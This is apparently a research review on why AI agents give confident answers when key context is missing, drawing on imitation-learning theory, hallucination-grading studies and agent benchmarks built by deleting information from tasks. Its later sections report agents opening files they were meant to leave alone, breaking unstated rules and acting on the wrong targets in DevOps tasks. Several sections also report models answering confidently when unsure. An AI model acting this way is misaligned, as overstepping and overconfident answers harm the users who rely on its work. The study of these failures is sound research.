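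The paper also has an example that is easier to take seriously than a planner that always does the opposite of what it should. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one possible hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold the winning hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he does hold it. Her call is sensible under both explanations, even though she wants to win in one and lose in the other.

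### How people manage it

The obvious objection to this argument is that people often correctly infer what others want. Anyone who knew Alice could probably tell which explanation was right by watching her play a few more hands, especially one in which she could see Bob's cards.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people can infer each other's wishes from behaviour, and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. For example, watching Alice play when she can see Bob's cards reveals what she wants only to someone who already assumes that she will act sensibly on what she sees.

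An AI model trained on vast amounts of human writing has presumably picked up many of these assumptions. It would be surprising if a current model concluded from the support log that the head wanted slow replies. The sign-flipped pair is therefore probably of little practical importance as a warning about language models.

Assumptions that everyone shares can rule out explanations that would be strange anywhere, such as a support team hating its customers. They don't help much in identifying local priorities, because two different explanations can be equally reasonable. For example, a firm might clear easy tickets first because it cares about average reply time or because its only specialist starts work at noon.

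Observing more behaviour can help if it includes a situation where the two explanations predict different actions. If the specialist comes in early one day and the team still starts with the easy tickets, the second explanation looks weaker. The priority is then identifiable, if the observer's assumptions about how the team plans are right. But a priority that nobody has yet had to act on leaves no such evidence. If the firm made its promise to the regulator last week, years of logs cover only what the team did before the promise.

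The shared assumptions also vary more than people tend to think. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, participants disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their values. An agent that has learned the most common assumptions may misread a person or firm that does not hold them.

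Knowing how a person plans may still not be enough to infer their priorities from their behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. For this person, joining a gym is worth −1 now, exercising is worth −16 at the next step, and the benefit is worth 30 at the step after that. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 and going home is worth 0, so the person joins. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

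Suppose an AI assistant that manages a person's calendar sees a gym membership and no visits, and has to decide whether to book a session or cancel the membership. Skalse and Abate point out that "best" has no single meaning here, because the person's preferences change with time. They also prove that when people discount future rewards in any way other than exponentially, their behaviour generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the right course of action. Exponential discounting, the standard assumption, means that each step of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. A good deal of psychological research suggests that people do not discount this way. The assistant could ask the person what to do, but the answer might depend on whether it asked in the evening or early in the morning.

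### Copying an expert who saw more

In imitation learning, a system learns from examples of expert behaviour, so an agent might be able to do what the experts did without knowing what they wanted. This works less well when the experts could see something that the system can't.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with drones that film cars on a motorway. The footage shows each car's speed and position but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the driver watches. In a simplified version, the right action depends on both the positions and the light, and the light is on half the time whatever the positions are. The expert driver always chooses the right action, but in the footage, drivers in the same position accelerate half the time and hold back half the time, apparently at random. A system that copies these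 frequencies perfectly chooses the right action only half the time.

Zhang and colleagues call an expert's performance imitable if the data determine a way of acting that relies only on what the imitator can see and matches the expert's results in every possible world that fits a given causal diagram. They prove that performance is imitable exactly when a "backdoor" condition holds.

In such a diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. The tail light has an arrow to the driver's action, because the driver responds to it, and another to the result, because accelerating is dangerous when the car ahead is braking. These arrows connect the action to the result by a route other than the action's own effect, which is why the route is called a back door. Testing the condition involves deleting the arrows that lead out of the action and considering situations that look the same to the imitator.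 If the action and the result would still be related, the back door is open and imitation can fail. If some set of visible facts removes the relation, the condition holds, and the imitator should take each action as often as the expert did given those facts.

The condition holds more often than the driving example might suggest. It always holds when the expert and the imitator see the same things, and plain copying then works. It also holds when the hidden fact influences the expert but makes no difference to the result, such as a billboard that a driver habitually slows down for.

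Sometimes an agent can make up for a hidden fact with facts it can see. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a driver who reacts to car horns and a self-driving car without a microphone. In their example, the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, so an imitator that can see in front, behind and to the side does not need to hear. Without the side cameras, its success falls from 100% to 50%.

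Or the expert may ignore the hidden fact in some circumstances. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of an imitator that doesn't know the speed limit. On an open road it learns to drive at an average of the experts' speeds, which may be too fast for a winding road and too slow for a motorway. In heavy traffic the limit makes no difference to how experts drive, so copying them works. A quick calculation on the diagram can test the ordinary backdoor condition, but Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding whether imitation is possible becomes NP-hard once such exceptions are taken into account, so no known method is fast on every large case.

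The support dashboard fails the condition because the promise to the regulator affects both which metric an informed manager picks and whether that pick is right, and the example is set up so that nothing in the input reveals the promise. An agent that copied the mix of choices made by informed managers at many such firms would match the odds, like the agent described earlier, and would do worse than one that always picks reply time.

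Giving the imitator all the available information can make imitation worse, as Zhang and colleagues show. In one of their tests, based on the motorway data, the imitator could also see whether a car on the left was braking. That car reacted to both the hidden tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the result. When the imitator ignored the car on the left, its results matched the expert's almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions. When it used the extra information, the distance rose to 0.29. It had learned to treat the other car's braking as a sign of the tail light, so it also reacted when the cause was the weather, which the expert never did. This imitator only copied correlations, and an agent that could work out why the other car was braking might avoid the error.

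Imitation is sometimes possible even when the backdoor condition fails, because the condition uses only the diagram and the numbers in the data can provide another way. Suppose an action affects the result only through an intermediate quantity that the records contain. If the imitator can learn from the data how actions change that quantity, it can look for a way of acting that reproduces the quantity's usual values. If it finds one, its results will match the expert's too. A support agent could use this approach if its choices affected the result only through, say, the number of repeat complaints, but somebody would still have to know that this was the quantity to reproduce.

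### Several steps

Agents usually take many actions in a row, and an early mistake may or may not affect the final result. Kumor and colleagues extend the backdoor condition to this case by working backwards from the last action. Each action must either satisfy the condition, given how the imitator will act afterwards, or have no influence on the result once the imitator has taken the later actions.

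The second possibility means that a later action can repair an earlier one. Suppose an agent has to guess a metric for the draft dashboard, and the compliance team then sends a form listing the metrics it requires. If the agent builds the final version from the form alone, its first guess does no harm, but if it edits the draft, the wrong metric may remain. The form can only help if it arrives before publication.

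Checking the steps separately can give the wrong answer in both directions. It can suggest that imitation is impossible when a later step would repair the damage. And Kumor and colleagues construct a two-step task that passes an older multi-step version of the backdoor test, although no imitator can do better than chance on it. They also compared methods on 10,000 randomly generated models for each of several diagrams. In the one where a later action could repair an earlier error, their method missed the expert's average result by 0.04 percentage points, about what chance variation would produce, while imitators that used all the visible facts missed by 0.26. The second gap is small too. In a typical random model, acting without the hidden fact evidently costs little. The failures at 50% come from examples that the researchers designed to be as bad as possible, so they show what can happen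 and not how often it does. (An imitator's own mistakes can also mislead it about what to do next, which is a separate problem.)

All these tests need a causal diagram, and Kumor and colleagues accept that the records alone are not enough to produce one. Drawing the diagram is fairly easy for driving, since engineers know that drivers can hear horns and that a camera cannot. For the dashboard, whoever draws it has to know that some managers were acting on a promise to a regulator, and anyone who knows that about a particular firm could tell the agent directly.

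## How a missing fact becomes a confident answer

An agent picks the wrong metric at some firms because the promise is missing from its context, but that doesn't explain why the agent sounds certain. It could have reported that it was only 70% sure.

An agent can lose its doubt about a missing fact in several ways. It may assume what is usually true, treat its own choice as evidence that the choice was right, or stick to that choice when feedback contradicts it. Developers may also have trained and selected the model with tests that reward guessing.

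### Filling in the usual case

A calibrated agent that always picks reply time is right in 70% of firms, but the manager works at only one firm. If that firm made the promise, the agent is wrong on every run because its input stays the same.

People often check an AI model's answer by asking again. Ten runs of this agent would all answer "reply time" whether or not the firm had made a promise, so the manager can't use their agreement to find out if there was one.

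Adding randomness does not make the check reliable. Suppose the agent picks reply time on 70% of runs and repeat complaints on the other 30%. Reply time is the wrong choice at a firm that made the promise, so a single run there is wrong 70% of the time. Two runs agree on reply time in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and on repeat complaints in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so 49/58 = 84% of the pairs that agree are wrong. A vote among many runs would almost always produce reply time.

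Agreement between repeated answers is a better sign that a model knows the answer if its guesses tend to vary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used such disagreement as a safeguard. The model answers each question twice and declines to give an answer if the two are inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The safeguard works for a birthday because there are 364 wrong dates, and a guessing model seldom picks the same one twice. It is less useful for the dashboard, where there are only two plausible metrics and most guesses would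 agree on the usual one.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help either. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when users leave out what they want, models fall back on what an average user would want. Different models make similar assumptions about this average user because they were trained on similar text. Liu and colleagues add that a larger model is better at predicting what the average user wants, but no better at predicting what a particular user wants.

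In the dashboard example, suppose a weak agent picks reply time 80% of the time, whatever the firm. It is right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases overall, and in 20% of cases at firms that made the promise. A better agent that always picks reply time is right in 70% of cases overall but never at those firms, so the overall score alone would show an improvement.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

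An agent's confidence can also rise from 70% to 100% without any new information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how with a game called prize-or-frog. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

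The model learns to predict the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model rightly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the model has to choose for itself. It still gives each box 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates as it would after a choice by the expert, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

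The 1 is the probability that the expert would choose box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would choose box 1 if the prize were in box 2. If the model happens to pick box 2, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 2. The model therefore predicts a prize every time, but the box it picks contains a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

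The error is in using the expert's 1 and 0 for a choice that the expert didn't make. The model would have picked box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation is

P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The notation "do" marks the choice as an intervention, meaning that it came from outside the process that produced the records and is not evidence of what the expert knew. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box because, as Ortega and colleagues put it, an agent can learn from the effects of its own actions but not from the actions themselves.

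Making this correction requires knowing whether the model's choice affects which answer is right. If a host waited for the model to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the model would be justified in being certain. Similarly, a firm might promise its regulator "better service" and never settle what that means. If the firm then adopts the agent's metric as its interpretation of the promise, that metric becomes the right one because the agent chose it.

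Suppose an agent has learned from dashboards made by managers who knew whether their firms had made a promise about repeat complaints, and those dashboards showed reply time only when there was no such promise. The agent now has to make a dashboard for a firm without having that information. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the firm made no promise, so it picks reply time as the likelier answer. It then reads its own draft as though an informed manager had written it, and its probability that the firm made no promise rises to 100%. Its next paragraph may say that the firm has no commitments on repeat complaints.

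This example is an illustration, and the proof applies to a model that has only learned to predict other people's actions. Language models start in much the same way, by learning to predict text whose writers often knew things they did not write down. But developers then train the models further, partly on the models' own outputs, which could teach them to treat their own statements as weaker evidence. The delusion also matters less when the input contains enough information to reveal the hidden fact, because the agent then has nothing more to infer from its own choice.

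Evidence from language models is suggestive at best. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions and told them always to answer. The models answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly, but when Moon then asked how likely their answers were to be correct, they mostly reported confidence near the maximum. They may have treated their own answers as evidence, but they may also have been overconfident from the start. A better test would compare a model's confidence in an answer it has just given with its confidence in the same answer from someone else.

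### Sticking to the first guess

The model in the box game opens only one box. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows that further rounds of feedback may not correct such a model. In its example, a learner repeatedly chooses among five levers, called "arms" because this is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. One arm is right for the whole episode. Each pull brings a plus or a minus, and this feedback is wrong a fixed share of the time. The learner has studied recordings of an expert who knows the right arm and usually pulls it.

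The learner starts by pulling an arm at random. If it treats that pull as if the expert had made it, it concludes that the arm is probably right, pulls it again, and counts the second pull as further evidence. In one setting, the learner kept pulling its first arm regardless of the feedback, and after 2,000 steps its success rate was still 1/5, no better than chance.

When the learner treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, that evidence can outweigh the feedback. Suppose the expert pulls the right arm 95% of the time and each of the other four 1.25% of the time, and the feedback is correct 80% of the time. The learner pulls an arm and gets a minus. If that arm is right, the chance of the expert pulling it and getting a minus is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. For each of the four other arms that could be right instead, the chance is 0.0125 × 0.8 = 0.01. The learner's confidence in its arm therefore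 rises from 20% to 0.19/(0.19 + 4 × 0.01) = 83%, when the minus should have lowered it.

If the learner leaves out the expert's probabilities because the expert did not make the pull, its confidence falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 4 × 0.8) = 6%. The gap widens if the learner pulls the same arm again and gets another minus.

| Confidence that the first arm is right | At the start | After one minus | After two |
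|---|---|---|---|
| Learner treats its pulls as the expert's | 20% | 83% | 99% |
| Learner treats its pulls as its own | 20% | 6% | 2% |

A worse expert would cause less trouble. If the expert pulled the right arm only 40% of the time, one minus would lower the first learner's confidence to 14%, and the learner would probably try another arm. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that a slight change in how often the expert or the feedback was wrong could determine whether a learner eventually matched the expert or got stuck.

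A learner can avoid this problem by learning from its own interaction. In one such method, DAgger, the learner acts and asks the expert what to do in the situations its own bad guesses lead to. If it has pulled arm 3 five times and got mostly minuses, the expert still recommends the correct arm. Over many episodes, the learner learns that the feedback predicts the expert's advice and its own early pulls don't. A learner that only studies recordings never sees what the expert would do after someone else's mistakes.

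Swamy and colleagues prove that learners trained on their own interaction can match the expert's average performance in the long run. The two main conditions are that the hidden fact can be identified from a long enough history and that the learner can recover from early mistakes. For a learner trained only on recordings, the best guarantee they could prove includes the sum of all its errors, early ones too, and they show that it does that badly on some problems.

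If the feedback is wrong exactly half the time, the first condition fails. A plus is as likely for a wrong arm as for the right one, so even a learner that updates correctly stays at 20% after every pull, and no training method can help. A manager who thanks the agent for whichever metric it picks gives this kind of feedback. A complaint from the regulator would be informative, but it may come after the firm has broken its promise, and a better dashboard next quarter would not undo that.

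Similar behaviour occurs in systems more realistic than the bandit. Swamy and colleagues cite reports of self-driving systems that repeated their last steering or braking action when their input included their previous actions. In their own tests with a simulated running robot, only the expert was given the target speed. Adding the last five time steps to the input of a learner trained on recordings made it perform worse, while the performance of a DAgger learner given the same history did not decline sharply. In another test, the learners received the target speed only at step 200. All of them then improved, but those trained on their own interaction improved the most.

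Such training needs an expert available to answer or a realistic simulator, and many workplaces have neither. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) prove that a learner with only fixed recordings can recover the expert's average action given the recorded history, if random disturbances simply add to the expert's actions and fade after a limited number of steps. The learner still cannot identify the facts that only the expert saw. For the dashboard, the average would still be the usual mixture of metrics unless the history contained some hint of the promise.

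### Early assumptions in long conversations

Language models also tend to keep their first guesses. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to models across several messages. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once.

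The models often filled in missing details with wrong assumptions, proposed a full solution too early, and still relied on it after the user supplied the details. Performance in the best runs fell only slightly, but the gap between the best and worst runs grew much wider. Comparing several runs would therefore reveal more here than for the dashboard, where the agent makes the same assumption every time.

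By the end of each conversation the model had all the information it needed, so missing context can explain the early guess but not the final error. The bandit learner also had enough feedback to find the right arm. But this similarity doesn't prove that the two failures have the same cause, and Laban and colleagues also blame the length of the models' answers.

Liu and colleagues instead consider early assumptions a rational result of training that rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. They think the problem arises later, when the user adds a detail without objecting to the model's assumption and the model treats this as approval. They propose having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction, guided by lessons from past failures, such as that a user who hasn't approved a solution is not satisfied with it. In their tests, which included the newer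 GPT-5.2, this recovered much of the lost performance.

That success counts against another of their claims, that the conversation lacks the necessary information. The information is missing in the early turns. But a model can't work out how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour from a general lesson about unhappy users, so if rewriting the conversation fixes the answer, the conversation must already have contained the number.

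Both sets of experiments used simulated users who let wrong assumptions pass. A real manager who saw the wrong metric in a draft might object at once. But the simulated users always supplied every detail eventually, and real users may not. The experiments also tested conversations rather than agents working through a firm's files, although an agent that keeps notes and drafts has even more of its own guesses to read.

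### Grading that rewards guessing

An agent that is only 70% sure of an answer may still give it without saying how sure it is, because its training favoured answers over admissions of doubt. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that ordinary grading encourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting doubt. This is true even of guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

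A penalty for wrong answers changes this. The table shows the expected score for putting reply time on the dashboard, a choice that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for "reply time" | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 | 0 |

If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can limit its guessing to questions where guessing is harmless.

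In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

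The 2025 paper also has a theory of why models invent facts, but the theory explicitly excludes missing context. In Kalai and colleagues' example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. They leave such cases out because nobody can judge the answer from the question alone. The grading argument still applies, whether the model has forgotten a birthday or was never told about a promise, because it requires only that the model is unsure which answer the grader will accept.

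In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results support part of the argument. With ordinary questions, the safeguard of answering twice lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores. The models also declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

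Moon found that smaller open models responded to the wording of the prompt but hardly to the size of the penalty. With a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Moon also trained one of the models to decline when its chance of being right was below the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

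The models in Moon's main comparison were far smaller than the leading ones, which did respond to the penalty in the other test. But a penalty can only help a model that has a good estimate of its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a similar rule, describes it as an incentive that does not ensure the model knows its true probability of success. An agent that has taken its own choice as evidence, and so raised its confidence from 70% to 100%, would answer at any penalty.

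None of these tests measures how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading, which would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini learned to decline often while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so that pressure can be overcome. Moon also found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about nine percentage points during preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Accuracy barely changed. Preference training does not use right-or-wrong benchmark scores directly, so grading is unlikely to be the only cause.

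For agents, a test's scoring rule may matter less than whether anyone is there to answer questions. If nobody replies, an agent that asks about the dashboard gets nothing, while one that guesses is right 70% of the time. If the test includes a manager who knows about the promise and will mention it when asked, an agent that asks can be right every time, so asking scores better than guessing under ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

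## Experiments that remove information from an agent's task

In most experiments that test agents on incomplete tasks, researchers take a task that agents can usually do, delete one piece of the instructions or make it vague, and grade the result against the original version. The files, tools and grading scheme stay the same, so a drop in the score shows how much the agent needed that piece. Researchers also choose, among other things, whether anyone will answer the agent's questions.

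To apply this design to the support dashboard, researchers would take a request that includes the sentence "We promised the regulator fewer repeat complaints," delete that sentence, and mark every metric except repeat complaints as wrong. An agent that always picks reply time would score 0%, even though that choice is right in 70% of firms. If the deleted sentence had been "We care most about quick replies," the same agent would score 100%. The drop in score therefore depends on which facts the researchers delete, and it doesn't show how often missing context misleads agents in ordinary work.

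If somebody answers an agent's questions during the test, the agent could do well by asking about everything. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) guards against this by removing details from only half of the tasks, such as the words "black" or "leather" from a shopping request. A good agent has to ask about the incomplete tasks and do the rest without asking.

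### The cost of a missing goal, source or rule

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, which omit or blur either the goal, the information about which data and tools to use, or the rules about what the agent must not do. The paper calls the information about data and tools "context", a narrower use of the word than in this report. The researchers ran every version three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

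In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. When the goal is blurred, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the request contains the file's name and some things to leave out, but no instruction about what to do. In another task, a sales report, the incomplete versions omit which of several sources is authoritative.

A run counts as a success if the agent finishes the original task and breaks none of the original rules.

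| What the request lacks | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal (blurred) | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal (missing) | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Data and tools (blurred) | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Data and tools (missing) | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules (blurred) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules (missing) | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

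Without the rules, agents finished the work as often as they did with complete instructions, but no run succeeded. Someone who checked only the finished work might miss these failures. On the access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve byte-identical reports, although in some of those runs it had opened files it was supposed to leave alone.

The 0% needs careful interpretation because the researchers graded agents against rules the agents had never seen, and sometimes gave instructions that led agents to break those rules. In a task about scheduling a meeting, the complete request forbids the agent to open a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes protected credentials. The version without rules drops both warnings and tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful. An agent that follows this instruction will break the hidden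 rule, as most people would.

The low scores for missing goals have a similar problem, because nobody answered the agents' questions. An agent that stopped to ask what to do with the file failed the task, even if the question was sensible. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. In 112 of its 141 runs with a missing goal, the agent broke no rules but left the task unfinished, and in 55 of those 112 it had asked for more information. The experiment therefore measures how missing information affects the person who wanted the work done, but it can't show whether the agent was at fault.

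How often agents asked for clarification depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw. The effect also varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). Anyone choosing a harness to make agents ask more often would need to test it with the model they plan to use.

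A model's success on complete requests was a poor predictor of its success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models on complete requests but the lowest on incomplete ones, at 17.0% and 13.6%, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Luna asked questions less often than any other model, so unanswered questions do not explain its low rate.

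### Deleting the details that matter

Some deletions do no harm because an agent can easily fill the gap. *LHAW*, which uses older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, describes a procedure for finding deletions that do harm. A language model splits a request into pieces of information. It gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly the task would go wrong without it (criticality), and another for how easily the agent could work it out (guessability). The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The required name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent can't guess it. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

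The model then removes one or two pieces of information. It can delete a detail or replace it with vague words or a generic phrase. For example, if the instruction is to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, the model can leave out the colour, change it to "a specific shade of blue" or change it to "an appropriate color".

Finally, agents try the altered task several times, and the researchers sort it by what happens.

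- It is outcome-critical if every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end in different states.
- It is benign if the attempts all succeed and end in the same state.
- It is a new task if every attempt fails against the original instructions but all of them reach the same result, and a language model judges that this result satisfies the altered request.

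Removing the age limit from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, for instance, leaves a clear request for all users. The researchers discard such new tasks, which is reasonable in a test of whether agents notice gaps, because the altered request doesn't look incomplete. But a request that is missing a promise to a regulator can look complete too. If every run picks reply time, and the judge accepts reply time as an answer to "choose the metric", the researchers would discard the dashboard request. They might still keep it, because the judge has instructions to reject answers that rest on unstated assumptions. In one batch of 233 altered tasks, 18 were new tasks, and for each of these, all runs agreed on an answer that was wrong for the original request.

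The final collection has 285 altered tasks from three existing benchmarks. The table shows the share that models solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models tested. In the last column, the agent could ask a simulated user questions. The simulated user was a language model that had the deleted text and answered only questions about it.

| Source of the tasks | Complete request | Incomplete request | Incomplete, with questions allowed |
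|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (work at a simulated software firm) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Scores fall by different amounts on the two sets of tasks partly because the researchers chose different proportions of outcome-critical tasks. Half of the MCP-Atlas tasks are outcome-critical, compared with 31 of the 100 code repairs. On the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 14%, then recovered to 70% when it could ask for the missing information. On the benign ones, it fell only to 90%. Part of that difference comes from how tasks are classified, because a task counts as outcome-critical only if agents have already failed it.

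On the code repairs, models that rarely asked gained little. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and went from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score on the complete requests. But asking was not always enough. At the simulated firm, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and rose only from about 34% to 40%, against 61.5% with complete requests. Bad questions may be part of the reason. A language model that reviewed the questions often found several rolled into one, and among failed runs it was nearly twice as likely to find that the agent had asked too little. (Whether a question is worth the interruption is a separate matter.)

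### Vague wording against missing wording

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether making a detail vague is worse than deleting it. In *LHAW*, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the tasks from the simulated firm when details were deleted, but only 19.2% when they were reworded vaguely. The researchers suggest that a vague phrase like "the file" often leads an agent to make a wrong assumption confidently, whereas a missing detail may prompt it to ask. This comparison used one model and one set of tasks. Huang and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was vague, and this held for goals, for data and tools, and for rules.

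Part of the disagreement comes from how Huang and colleagues score runs in which the agent asks a question. Agents asked much more often when the goal was missing than when it was blurred, and an unanswered question usually meant an unfinished task. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened if someone had answered, by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything the agent lacks and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

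| What the request lacks | Runs in which the agent asked | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (blurred) | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal (missing) | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Data and tools (blurred) | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Data and tools (missing) | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules (blurred) | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules (missing) | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

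For goals, vague wording becomes the worse of the two, as in *LHAW*. The difference narrows for data and tools and hardly changes for rules.

The remaining difference probably depends on whether the agent can tell that something is missing. A missing goal is easy to notice, because the request then doesn't ask for anything. A request without its rules looks complete, whereas a vaguely worded rule at least shows that a rule exists. Deletion can also leave an obvious gap. In *LHAW*, removing "horizontally centered" from the spreadsheet instructions left an instruction to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells". Vague wording can hide such a gap. Like the request without rules, the dashboard request looks complete, because nothing in it suggests that anybody promised anything.

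### Acting on the wrong thing

Vague wording does more damage when an agent can delete files or change live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 69 kinds of task in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, each based on a real incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary how clearly the user states the action, how precisely they name its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. The researchers gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five pairings of model and harness, with the agents' confirmation prompts switched off.

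Making the target ambiguous did the most harm. Requests ranged from naming the exact object to using a phrase, such as "the old one", that fitted several objects. From the clearest requests to the most ambiguous, the share of runs in which the agent acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. When it did act, the share of runs in which it did what the user intended and nothing more fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, and the share in which it touched something it should have left alone rose from 9.6% to 75.1%.

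Across all wordings, agents hit a wrong target or went too far in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the pairing. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range was 27% to 46%.

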